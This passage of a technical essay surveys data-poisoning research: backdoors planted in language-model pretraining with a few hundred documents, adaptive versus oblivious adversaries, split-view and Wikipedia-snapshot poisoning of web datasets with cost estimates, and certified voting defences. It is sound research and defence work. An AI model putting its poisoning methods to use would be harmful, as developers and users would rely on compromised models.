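The arrangement of the poisons did matter somewhat. A model updates its parameters after each batch of examples, and when a batch contained many poisons, the attack needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suggest the model must make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. An attacker whose documents are scattered at random through a huge training set would rarely have this problem.

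It is less clear whether such a backdoor would remain in a finished product. Once the German backdoor was working almost perfectly, further training on clean text slowly weakened it, and how quickly depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. The researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. Producing gibberish and switching language are also simple behaviours, and a more complex one, such as taking harmful actions in particular situations, could take more documents to plant.

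The attacker in these experiments only needs to know roughly where the developer collects training text and a phrase that rarely occurs there. The phrase needs to be rare because a common one would be followed by ordinary text in many clean documents, which would counteract the poisoned ones.

### Adding an association instead of moving a boundary

The logistic example suggests why clean data matter so little to a backdoor with a new trigger. The model answers "bird" when b + τ is positive, where b comes from the ordinary features and τ from the trigger. An image without the trigger does not depend on τ, so training on it leaves τ unchanged. Suppose a typical truck has b = −4, b stays fixed, and η is the size of each training step. A triggered truck with the false label "bird" raises τ by

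η / (1 + e^(τ − 4)).

Summing these steps shows that τ reaches 4 after the model trains on about 5/η poisoned examples. With η = 0.1, that is about 50 examples, whether D contains ten thousand images or ten million.

In the earlier threshold example, the attacker had to move an average that included every clean example, so ten times as much clean data required about ten times as many poisons. The attacker also had to know or estimate where the threshold was.

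Real networks use the same parameters for many purposes, so training on clean data can weaken a backdoor even if none of the examples contain the trigger. This may be why the German backdoor faded.

The spam attack is in between. It creates a nearly new association for words that are rare in the victim's email, but every legitimate message that contains one of these words lowers that word's score. If the victim had ten times as much email with the same mix of words, 101 attack emails would raise the score of the rarest word in the table to only 0.67 instead of 0.95.

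When an availability attack relies on noise, the model may learn the association between the noise and the label however many clean images there are, but the attack works only if the model learns little else. A backdoor attack is not weakened when the model also learns the ordinary features.

A clean-label targeted attacker can't add a new association in this way, because the target has no trigger. The attacker has to overcome what the model has already learned about the target's features from the victim's clean data, and can't see how strong that association is.

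## What is it worth, in theory, to see the training sample?

The attacks described so far differ in method and budget as well as in what the attacker knows, so we can't tell from them how much the best possible attacker would gain by seeing the victim's training data. Theorists study this by comparing two attackers with the same budget, unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the learning algorithm and the data distribution. Only one of them sees the training sample before choosing the corruption.

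### Two adversaries with the same budget

*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) describes both adversaries in one framework. Let Q be the distribution from which the victim draws the clean training set D. A cost function ρ measures how much a corruption changes a distribution, and the adversary can only make corruptions for which ρ is at most η.

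- An oblivious adversary replaces Q with another distribution Q̂, where ρ(Q, Q̂) ≤ η. The victim then draws the training set from Q̂.
- An adaptive adversary waits until the victim has drawn D from Q, reads it, and replaces it with D̂, where ρ(D, D̂) ≤ η. For this purpose, a dataset counts as the distribution that picks each of its examples equally often.

The cost function determines what kind of corruption is possible. If the adversary can only add examples, Q̂ must have the form (1 − η)Q + ηE, where E is any distribution the adversary chooses. With η = 5%, the adaptive version can add 52 poisons to 1,000 clean examples. Other cost functions let the adversary delete examples, change their labels or replace them entirely.

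The oblivious adversary is an idealised attacker without D, because it knows Q exactly, whereas an attacker with a disjoint substitute has to estimate Q. In the earlier threshold example, the theory would concern the difference between 53 poisons for an attacker who knew the clean threshold and 74 for one who knew only the distributions.

An adaptive adversary is harder to withstand because it chooses its corruption after seeing the training sample. Against an oblivious adversary, the learner must succeed on most samples for each possible corruption, but the samples on which it fails can differ from one corruption to the next. An adaptive adversary can pick whichever corruption works on the sample it sees, so for most samples, the learner must withstand every possible corruption.

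### A hundred coin flips

Suppose the victim's data are 100 flips of a fair coin and the budget is 5%. The oblivious adversary can change the coin's probability of heads to anything between 0.45 and 0.55. The adaptive adversary sees the 100 results and can change up to five of them.

To get fewer than 50 heads, the oblivious adversary lowers the probability of heads to 0.45, while the adaptive adversary turns over up to five heads, which works if there were at most 54 to begin with. To get exactly 50, the oblivious adversary can do no better than leave the coin fair, but the adaptive adversary succeeds whenever the original number of heads was between 45 and 55.

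| Attacker's goal | No attack | Oblivious adversary | Adaptive adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 heads | 46.0% | 81.7% | 81.6% |
| Exactly 50 heads | 8.0% | 8.0% | 72.9% |

Seeing the flips doesn't help with the first goal. The oblivious adversary does slightly better, because its budget limits only the average number of changes, so it sometimes gets more than five by luck. For the second goal, the attacker has to correct the chance error in this particular sample, and only the adaptive adversary can see that error.

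The difference can be much larger. Blanc and colleagues mention an algorithm that accepts a sample if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With a million coin flips, an adaptive adversary can always reach a multiple of 100 by turning over at most 50 coins, or 0.005% of the data. An oblivious adversary with a 5% budget succeeds only about 1% of the time.

Nobody would train a model by such a rule, but some poisoning attacks also depend on chance features of D. Bullseye Polytope, for example, failed because of real frog images near the target.

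### Drawing more data and using a random part of it

The victim can take away most of the adaptive adversary's advantage by collecting more data than it needs and using a random subset of it. Suppose the victim collects 10,000 flips, the adversary turns over up to 500 of them, and the victim then counts the heads in a random selection of 100. The adaptive adversary can make exactly half of the 10,000 flips heads, but it does not know which 100 the victim will select, so the probability of exactly 50 heads among those 100 is again about 8%. Even if the victim collects only 200 flips and selects 100, the adversary's success rate falls from 73% to about 11%.

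Random selection does not protect against the other goal. With 10,000 flips, the adaptive adversary can lower the share of heads to about 45%, and the selection then contains fewer than 50 heads about 82% of the time. The adaptive adversary is now only as strong as the oblivious one, but the oblivious one was already strong for this goal.

Blanc and colleagues proposed this method, called subsampling, as a general way to make the two adversaries equivalent. They proved that it works when the adversary can only add examples and conjectured that it works for every reasonable type of corruption. Blanc and Valiant proved the general result, first circulated in 2024, in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2026).

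Their theorem starts with any algorithm that uses n examples. The modified algorithm collects m examples, selects n of them at random and runs the original algorithm on those. Now take any yes-or-no test of the output, such as whether the trained model misclassifies a chosen photograph. Compare the best oblivious adversary against the original algorithm with the best adaptive adversary against the modified one. Their probabilities of success differ by at most ε if m is at least a constant times

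n⁴(ln c)²/ε⁴.

Here c is the largest number of possible results when the adversary corrupts a single example. If the adversary can only delete examples, c is 2, because each example is either kept or deleted. If it can replace an example with anything, c is the number of all possible examples. The modified algorithm is also efficient if the original was.

The theorem extends to some attackers between the two extremes. In a model that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, the adversary sees the examples that came before each corruption but not later ones, much like a poisoner who holds part of D. Another intermediate adversary plants a fixed set of poisons before the victim draws D, as a poisoner with a disjoint substitute does. Blanc and Valiant show that, when adversaries corrupt the sample by adding examples, both of these intermediate adversaries are equivalent to the fully oblivious and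 fully adaptive ones after subsampling.

Theorists can now prove that an algorithm withstands an oblivious adversary, which is often easier, and then use the theorem to extend the result to an adaptive adversary. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) does this for linear classifiers whose inputs are lists of +1s and −1s.

### Why random selection works

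The proof is simplest when the adversary can only add examples. For any one set of poisons fixed in advance, the chance that a clean sample is much more vulnerable to it than expected shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. An adaptive adversary could still succeed by choosing among a huge number of sets after seeing the sample. But the victim uses only n of the examples, so the result would hardly change if the adversary used many copies of about n²/ε different poisons. The number of sets to consider then stays fixed as the sample grows, so a large enough sample is probably not much more vulnerable than expected to any of them.

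This argument fails when the adversary can delete examples. We can list possible poisons before the victim draws D, but whether deleting the seventh example is useful depends on what that example is. Blanc and Valiant therefore use another approach, in which an oblivious adversary imitates the adaptive one.

A single oblivious adversary cannot always do this. Suppose the data are fair coin flips and the adversary can change half of them. After seeing the sample, an adaptive adversary can turn over the less common side, so that the flips are all heads half of the time and all tails otherwise. Two flips picked at random will then be both heads or both tails, each half of the time. No single coin produces this pattern in independent flips, but an adversary who first chooses at random between an all-heads coin and an all-tails coin reproduces it exactly.

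The main step of the proof shows that such a random choice among oblivious adversaries can always imitate the adaptive one after subsampling, to within a small error. At least one oblivious adversary in the mixture must do at least as well as the average, so the adaptive adversary has at most a small advantage over the best of them.

To find the mixture, we look at k randomly chosen examples from the corrupted sample. In the coin example, a single flip determines whether the rest are heads or tails. More generally, the pinning lemma implies that once we know these k values, a few other randomly chosen examples are nearly independent of each other. Each possible set of k values then gives one oblivious adversary in the mixture.

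The bound on m comes from keeping two errors below ε. Ignoring constants, the dependence that remains among the n selected examples causes an error of about n√(ln c / k), so k has to be about n² ln c / ε². Each oblivious adversary must also stay within the budget. Knowing k corrupted examples gives some information about the rest of the sample, which can cause an error of about n√(k ln c / m), so m has to be about n²k ln c / ε². Substituting for k gives an m of about n⁴(ln c)²/ε⁴.

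### How much extra data does the victim need?

For some tasks, the victim needs much more data to withstand an adversary who sees the sample. Blanc and Valiant give the example of estimating how many different items are in a collection by drawing items at random and putting each one back. If the collection has a million items, the victim should see the first repeat after roughly 1,200 draws, and an earlier repeat suggests a smaller collection. An oblivious adversary who removes half of the distribution changes this estimate by only a constant factor. An adaptive adversary who can delete half of the draws deletes the repeats. This works until the number of draws is a sizeable fraction of the number of items, so the victim needs a number of draws roughly proportional to the number of items instead of its square root.

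Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found a similar gap in a standard statistical problem. The victim has measurements of d features, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. It has to decide whether the true averages are all zero or whether the vector of averages has length at least α. The adversary controls a share η of the measurements, where η is well below α. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of measurements the victim needs against an oblivious adversary is the largest of

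√d/α², dη³/α⁴ and min(d^(2/3)η^(2/3)/α^(8/3), dη/α²).

Against an adaptive adversary, it is the larger of

√d/α² and dη²/α⁴.

With a million features, α = 0.1 and η = 1%, these formulas give about 215,000 measurements against the oblivious adversary and a million against the adaptive one.

The reason is again a chance feature of the sample. A natural test adds up all the measurements and checks whether the total is too long. If G is the sum of the clean measurements and B is the sum of the poisons, the squared length of the total is

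‖G‖² + 2G·B + ‖B‖².

Even when the true averages are zero, G points in some direction by chance. An oblivious adversary has to choose B without knowing that direction, so in d dimensions the correlation between B and G is only about 1/√d, or 0.001 with a million features. An adaptive adversary can point B along G or against it, which makes the middle term much larger. A test that checks for suspicious groups of measurements can limit this but cannot prevent it completely.

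Canonne and colleagues also show that the gap remains when both adversaries are limited to adding measurements, as most poisoners are, so it does not depend on the adaptive adversary's ability to remove clean ones.

Canonne and colleagues' result is consistent with Blanc and Valiant's equivalence theorem, which allows for the victim needing more data when the adversary sees the sample. In the problem's worst case, a victim who needs n measurements against an oblivious adversary needs about n^(4/3) against an adaptive one. If n is a million, that is a hundred million. The theorem guarantees only that data proportional to n⁴ is enough, apart from the factors involving c and ε.

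The theorem gives no limit if the adversary can choose among infinitely many results when corrupting a single example, because ln c is then infinite. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, describe such a problem, where a victim can learn the distribution despite an oblivious adversary who adds examples, but no amount of data is enough against an adaptive one. They call it "somewhat contrived", and data on a computer have finite precision, so this case matters mainly for the theory.

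The gap in mean testing may not matter much in practice either. The test that needs less data against an oblivious adversary is too slow to be practical. Canonne and colleagues give evidence that any fast test needs about as much data against an oblivious adversary as against an adaptive one.

There is also no gap if the victim wants to estimate the averages to within α instead of testing whether they are zero. This takes about d/α² measurements against either adversary, or a hundred million in the example above. Canonne and colleagues say the same appears to be true of linear regression. This agrees with Jagielski and colleagues' experiments on poisoning regression models, where substitute data usually worked about as well as the victim's own.

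### What does not follow for a fixed learner

The theorem compares an algorithm that faces an oblivious adversary with a modified algorithm that faces an adaptive adversary and has more data to choose from. It does not show that a particular neural network, trained on all of a particular dataset, is equally vulnerable to both adversaries.

The amount of extra data in the theorem is also far more than any victim could collect. Suppose a victim trains on 1,000 examples in two classes, the adversary can only change labels, and ε is 0.1. Ignoring the unknown constant, m is then about 5 × 10¹⁵. If the adversary can replace a CIFAR-10 picture with any other, ln c is about 17,000 and m is about 3 × 10²⁴. These amounts are enough for every possible algorithm and attack, and a particular victim might need much less. In the coin example, doubling the data removed most of the adaptive adversary's advantage.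 But we can't tell from the theorem which victims would need less.

For a fixed learner, seeing the sample can make a large difference. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) proved this for LASSO, the form of linear regression mentioned earlier. LASSO sets many weights to exactly zero, so researchers use it to find which features matter. In a medical dataset, for example, it might select the genes related to a disease. The attacker wants it to select an irrelevant gene as well.

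Some irrelevant features will be correlated with the disease in the sample by chance, and these need the fewest poisons. An attacker who sees the data can find the most vulnerable feature, while one who knows only the distribution has to guess. Deng and colleagues prove that the difference in their success rates can be as large as we like. For any number of poisons, they can construct a problem in which, for example, an attacker who sees the data succeeds at least 99% of the time and one who can't see it succeeds at most 1%.

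The paper also reports an experiment with 300 artificial records and 500,000 features. We can estimate how much chance helps an attacker who sees the records. The correlation between an irrelevant feature and the response has a standard deviation of about 1/√300 = 0.058. Among 500,000 such features, the largest correlation should be more than 0.25, while a randomly chosen feature has an average correlation of zero. Both attackers used the same kind of poison, identical records with a 1 for the chosen feature, a 1 for the response and 0 for everything else. The attacker who had to choose the feature at random needed significantly more of them.

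Deng and colleagues varied the share of the records that the attacker could see from 0% to 100%, in steps of five percentage points. The attacker needed gradually fewer poisons as coverage increased. In two genetic datasets, with 171 and 187 people and thousands of genes each, even an attacker with half of the records could not identify the most vulnerable gene. In some cases, an attacker with 20% of the data did little better than one with none. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the number of poisons needed fell faster as coverage increased, which Deng and colleagues attribute to less noisy data. They show these results only as curves.

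Jagielski and colleagues also attacked LASSO in their regression experiments, but they aimed to raise the average error, which depends on broad properties of the distribution. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the attacker had to find the one feature that was vulnerable by chance. How much seeing D helps therefore depends on the attacker's goal as well as on the learner.

Blanc and colleagues point out that their theorem applies to this attack, so LASSO would withstand the adaptive adversary if it first subsampled from a larger dataset. This defense is of little use to researchers who have data on only 187 patients.

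Blanc and colleagues prove that statistical query algorithms need no modification. These algorithms use only averages over the data, not individual examples, and must work even if each average is slightly wrong. If the sample is large enough to estimate these averages accurately, an adaptive adversary has almost no advantage over an oblivious one. For example, a rule that checks whether heads are clearly in the minority can tolerate small errors in the average, but a rule that checks for exactly 50 heads cannot.

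Training a neural network also uses averages, since each step follows the average gradient over a batch of examples. But the result for statistical query algorithms holds only if small errors in those averages do no harm. Suciu and colleagues found with StingRay that a difference as small as the order in which the software processes the examples can change an attack's outcome, so we cannot assume that the result covers targeted attacks on neural networks.

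## Does keeping training data secret protect the victim?

Keeping the training sample secret can make it harder for attackers to exploit its chance features, such as an irrelevant gene that happens to be correlated with a disease. Secrecy also weakened the StingRay attack on the Drebin malware detector, although Suciu and colleagues concluded that keeping training examples secret gave only limited protection. Secrecy makes no difference to an attacker who sends dictionary words to a spam filter or pastes the same glasses onto other people's faces.

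Secrecy protects best when outsiders cannot collect similar data themselves, as with malware that only one security company's customers have encountered. Many security companies also hide some of the features their systems use. Hiding features did more to stop the StingRay attack on the Drebin malware detector than hiding training examples did. A system that predicts which software flaws hackers will exploit may have less secret data, because it can learn from public reports.

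The training data only have to stay secret until the attacker has placed the poisons. A leak after training helps the attacker only against later models, but companies often retrain on mostly the same data, so one leak can expose several future versions. Leaked data are also harder to replace than a stolen password, since a new malware collection may take years to build. The company may never learn of the leak, because employees and contractors can copy the data without leaving a trace.

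### How much outsiders know about web datasets

A victim that trains on a published dataset keeps little of its training data secret. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied image collections such as LAION-400M, which has about 400 million entries. The maintainers publish only a web address and a caption for each image, and each victim downloads the images separately. Anyone can read the list and download almost the same data.

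The copies differ because web pages disappear or change. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that users of LAION datasets are therefore likely to have different subsets. Carlini and colleagues compared the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, as downloaded in 2018, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. An attacker who downloaded the dataset in 2023 would have had exact copies of a third of the 2018 images and changed versions of more than half.

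An attacker can also use the list to find images they could replace. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and put new images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the victim downloads something different from what the maintainer saw. They estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

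The attacker cannot change the captions, but can buy domains whose images already have suitable captions. To test this, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen image the label they wanted 60% of the time. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

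They also bought some of the expired domains and recorded who requested images from them. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no evidence of such an attack on the two datasets they checked.

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but editors soon remove most vandalism. Developers usually train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia makes by going through the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can estimate when the snapshot will reach an article, usually to within about 30 minutes, and make a false edit just before then. The snapshot keeps the edit even if an editor later removes it from the live page.

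Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%. Limits on how fast one person can edit would make such large attacks unlikely, but an attacker may need only a few articles.

### What the maintainers have fixed

Six of the image datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with cryptographic hashes, according to the revised paper. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing the file almost certainly changes the code, so a victim can discard any image that differs from the one the maintainer saw. Carlini and colleagues added this check as an option to the most popular download program, but three datasets released after they first published the attack still had no hashes.

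The check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, such as when a website resizes its pictures. In Conceptual Captions 3M, it would have rejected 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still online. A looser check that accepts similar-looking images would keep more of them, but an attacker could design poisons to pass it. Neither check helps if the image was already poisoned when the maintainer first saw it.

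The researchers proposed snapshotting Wikipedia articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimate would protect 89.5% of them from a randomly timed edit. Another option is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report that Wikipedia has changed its procedure.

None of these fixes makes the data secret. Hashes even help an attacker confirm which images match the maintainer's, but they make those images much harder to replace.

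### Training on a secret random part

A victim whose data are public can still train on a random subset of what it collects and keep the choice of subset secret. Blanc and Valiant analysed this subsampling. The choice is easier to keep secret than a whole dataset. The victim can make it just before training, after the attacker has placed the poisons, and can choose a new subset for the next model.

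However, an attacker who has the full collection still knows a lot about any random part of it. If the collection contains no frogs similar to the target photograph, no part of it does either. Chance correlations also carry over. Suppose the victim in the LASSO example collects 600 records and trains on a secret half. The attacker picks the irrelevant feature most correlated with the response in all 600 records, with a correlation of about 0.2. On average, that feature will have about the same correlation in the 300 records the victim uses. An attacker who could see those 300 records could find a feature with a correlation of more than 0.25, so secrecy removes only about 30% of the attacker's advantage. To remove 90%, the victim would have to collect 100 times as many records as it uses.

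Random selection also discards some of the poisoned examples, but the attacker can add more. If a language model needs 250 poisoned documents to learn a backdoor and the developer trains on a random half of the text it collects, the attacker needs to plant about 540 documents for a 95% chance that at least 250 are selected.

This protection makes the victim's model less accurate. In Yu and colleagues' noise experiments, training on only a fifth of CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by about eight percentage points. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) trained a different network on much smaller parts of the dataset. Its accuracy was 56.4% with a fiftieth of the data, or about 1,000 images, and 35.2% with 200 images. Leaving out half the data may be practical for a victim with billions of examples, but probably not for one with a few thousand.

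### Voting, which does not depend on secrecy

Levine and Feizi use the rest of the data too. Their method divides the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on every new input. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides the sum by k, and uses the remainder as the part's number.

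Adding or removing one example therefore changes only one part, and so at most one vote. Let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning class and n₂ the number for its closest rival. The result cannot change if the attacker adds or removes at most

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

examples, where t is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose 50 models classify a photograph, with 31 votes for "frog", 12 for "ship" and seven for other classes, and "frog" wins ties. The formula divides the 19-vote lead by two and rounds down to nine. In the worst case, nine poisons each turn a "frog" vote into a "ship" vote, and "frog" still wins by 22 to 21, but a tenth could reverse the result. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another.

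This guarantee, called a certificate, holds even if the attacker has all of D and knows the rule that assigns examples to parts. Keeping the rule secret would still make the attack harder. Ten poisons assigned at random would reach about nine different parts, and only about six of those would belong to models that had voted "frog".

The table gives Levine and Feizi's results. The last column is the number of added or removed examples the vote can withstand while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly. GTSRB is a collection of images of German traffic signs.

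| Dataset | Parts | Examples per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
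| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Handwritten digits can be learned from as few as 20 examples, so the victim can divide the training set into thousands of parts. On CIFAR-10, the vote is about 25 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network and withstands only nine poisons, fewer than the 25 Narcissus used on the same dataset. The certificate covers at most half as many changes as there are models, and each replaced image counts as two changes, so certifying against the 1,000 replaced images in the LAION test would take at least 4,000 models.

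Wang and Feizi (2023) explain in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the certificates also cover backdoors, as long as the trigger does not fool models trained without poisons. A Narcissus trigger might fool them, because the attacker designs it to resemble the target class.

Training many models need not take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi used narrower networks for the smaller parts of ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million pictures that they shrank to 64 × 64 pixels. Training 16 networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large one. But the 16 networks took 119 seconds to classify 50,000 images, compared with 15 seconds for the large one, and they can withstand at most eight changes.

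### Have the certificates improved?

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets more protection from the same data by using each example in several models in a planned way. Such improvements may be limited. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the models learn from as few examples as possible, but this depends on a conjecture the paper does not prove in general.

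The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn its features from all the images and take labels only from its own part. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi's vote was 89.0% accurate and withstood 392 changed labels by the measure in the table. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) improves on such guarantees by also calculating how well each model withstands changed labels. A few robust models then gave stronger guarantees than a very large number of weaker ones. The exact calculation applies only to sufficiently wide networks.

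Dividing the data is harder when examples depend on each other. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) studies networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other. Simply dividing the labels into 100 parts reduced accuracy to just over 20%. The paper's method generally restored accuracy to 70–80%, but could certify almost nothing when the attacker could change both labels and links.

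A vote may also stop attacks that its certificate does not cover. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that altered 10% of the data used to teach a language model which answers people prefer. The attack succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against a single model, depending on the topic and settings, but at most 3% against a vote of 20 models. This result covers only one attack, and a different one might succeed more often.

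### Which attacker should researchers test against?

Most defences have no certificate, so researchers have to test them against attacks and decide what the attacker knows. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, gave their attacker the training data, the features and the model, which they call "a worst case scenario". The attacker looked for poisons that would do a lot of damage without standing out from the clean data. These poisons got past existing defences, some of which made the model less accurate than it was with no defence.

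The argument for testing a defence against an attacker who has the victim's training data is that the defence should still work if the data leak. A defence that stops this attacker will probably also stop one who has to use substitute data. Attacks also improve, so a defence that only stops today's less informed attackers may soon fail. *Improved Certified Defenses* similarly argues for seeking guarantees even though many current attacks are fragile.

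An attacker with all the victim's training data does not always do the most damage. In the regression experiments of Jagielski and colleagues, an attacker with substitute data often did more damage than one with the victim's data. The attacker in the 2026 study also did not know which defence the victim used, and might have done more damage with that knowledge.

Tests with powerful attackers may instead exaggerate the danger. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that published attacks often relied on unusual conditions. When they reproduced the original set-ups, the feature collision attack succeeded 92% of the time and the Convex Polytope attack 88%. When the victim used standard training methods, including randomly cropping and flipping its images, these rates fell to 51% and 19%. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when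 the target photograph was flipped from left to right.

They then tested several attacks under the same conditions, against a victim who fine-tuned a pretrained network. The table gives the success rates when the victim used the network the attacker had designed the poisons for, and when the victim used other architectures.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, known network | CIFAR-10, other networks | TinyImageNet, known network | TinyImageNet, other networks |
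|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

A victim needs realistic figures like these to decide whether a defence is worth using. Giving up 25 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 makes little sense if the likely attacks almost never work. But a low success rate can still be dangerous if the attacker has many targets. If each attempt has an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 independent targets would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

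These tests hide the victim's network from the attacker, so they don't show how much protection comes from hiding the data. To measure that, researchers could run the same attack twice against each defence, giving the attacker D in one run and a disjoint substitute of the same size in the other. A victim can rarely be sure that its data have not leaked, so it should choose a defence mainly by the result with D, and preferably by a test in which the attacker also knows the defence. The result with the substitute is a better estimate of the present risk if the data are still secret.
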